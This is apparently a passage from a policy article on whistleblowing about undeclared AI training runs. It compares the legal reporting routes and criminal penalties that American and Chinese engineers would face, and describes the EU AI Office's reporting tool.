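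Even if the post is true, its author took a different risk from someone exposing a state program. The alleged victims were other Chinese companies, and the author could claim to be helping the country by defending engineers who were trying to make Chinese chips as good as American ones. China's leaders could punish Huawei managers without admitting any fault of their own, much as they blamed local officials after SARS, but they could not do that if an engineer exposed a training run they had ordered. The post also described a company's dishonesty, whereas an account of a military project would almost certainly reveal state secrets.

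### Europe's reporting tool

The European Union has a more direct channel, an online tool that its AI Office opened in November 2025. People who work with AI developers can use it to report breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblowing rules have covered such reports. These rules protect employees, contractors, relatives who might face retaliation at work and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press.

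The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, so their staff could send relevant information to the AI Office. But the office could not stop an employer in California from dismissing an engineer or the police in Beijing from arresting one. The act also does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

### An undeclared training run at a military site

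Suppose the United States and China have promised to declare every training run above an agreed size, but neither has changed its laws on secrets or whistleblowing. In each country, an engineer works for a private AI company at a military site. Each engineer discovers that her government has not declared a classified training run at her site that is far above the agreed size.

Each would first need evidence, but neither could lawfully photograph the machines or take documents home, and neither could discuss the run by ordinary telephone or email. The American might start with a manager cleared to know about it. Existing federal law protects most defence contractors' staff if they report a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Undeclared training might not qualify, because an informal promise between two presidents is not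 American law. Intelligence contractors come under separate rules. A bill to expand protections for contractors was on the House calendar for 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

The Chinese engineer could tell her manager or her company's Party committee. Her report might stop the run, and even earn her a reward, if the manager had hidden it from the leadership. But if the leadership had ordered the run, reporting it would only have marked her as a risk.

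| Whom she tells | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| A manager cleared to know | Lawful, with uncertain protection | Lawful, with no specific protection |
| An official watchdog | Lawful: an inspector general | Lawful: the military's discipline commission |
| The legislature | Lawful through official procedures | No independent committee to tell |
| A newspaper at home | Crime: up to 10 years for each charge | Crime: usually up to 3 years, or 7 in especially serious cases |
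| A foreign government or international inspectors | Crime: 10 years or more, up to death in limited cases | Crime: up to death |

If her manager did nothing, the American could go to the Defense Department's inspector general, who could investigate and inform Congress. From January, members of the party opposed to the president will chair the committees that might hear her complaint. They could question officials in secret or refuse to fund the project. They might also keep quiet because they decided that a lead over China justified breaking a promise.

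A member of Congress could lawfully make the information public even though the engineer could not. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in the legislature. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of Ellsberg's documents aloud at a hearing. A rival government could then learn of the run without the engineer breaking the law, but only if a legislator accepted the political risk.

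The Chinese engineer could next lawfully report to the armed forces' discipline commission. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so it would help only if a general had acted alone. If the leadership had approved the run and she kept reporting it, she might lose her job, her passport or her freedom. She would also have to consider what officials might do to her parents.

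Neither engineer has a lawful way to tell the other government or an international inspectorate about the classified run, and their governments' promise to declare the run would not give them one. The American could try to leave the country before she spoke, but she would face prosecution if she returned or was extradited. The Chinese engineer might be unable to leave.

Even if the project moved to an ordinary commercial data center and the run were unclassified, neither engineer would have a protected way to give the inspectors the technical details they would need to check her story. A 2016 law would give the American immunity for disclosing the company's trade secrets in confidence to federal or state officials to report a suspected crime or other violation, but it does not cover reports to foreign officials. An employee who gave trade secrets to foreign officials could lose her job, and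 she could face up to 15 years in prison if prosecutors showed that she meant to benefit a foreign government. China has made it a separate crime to supply trade secrets illegally to foreigners, with sentences of more than five years in serious cases.
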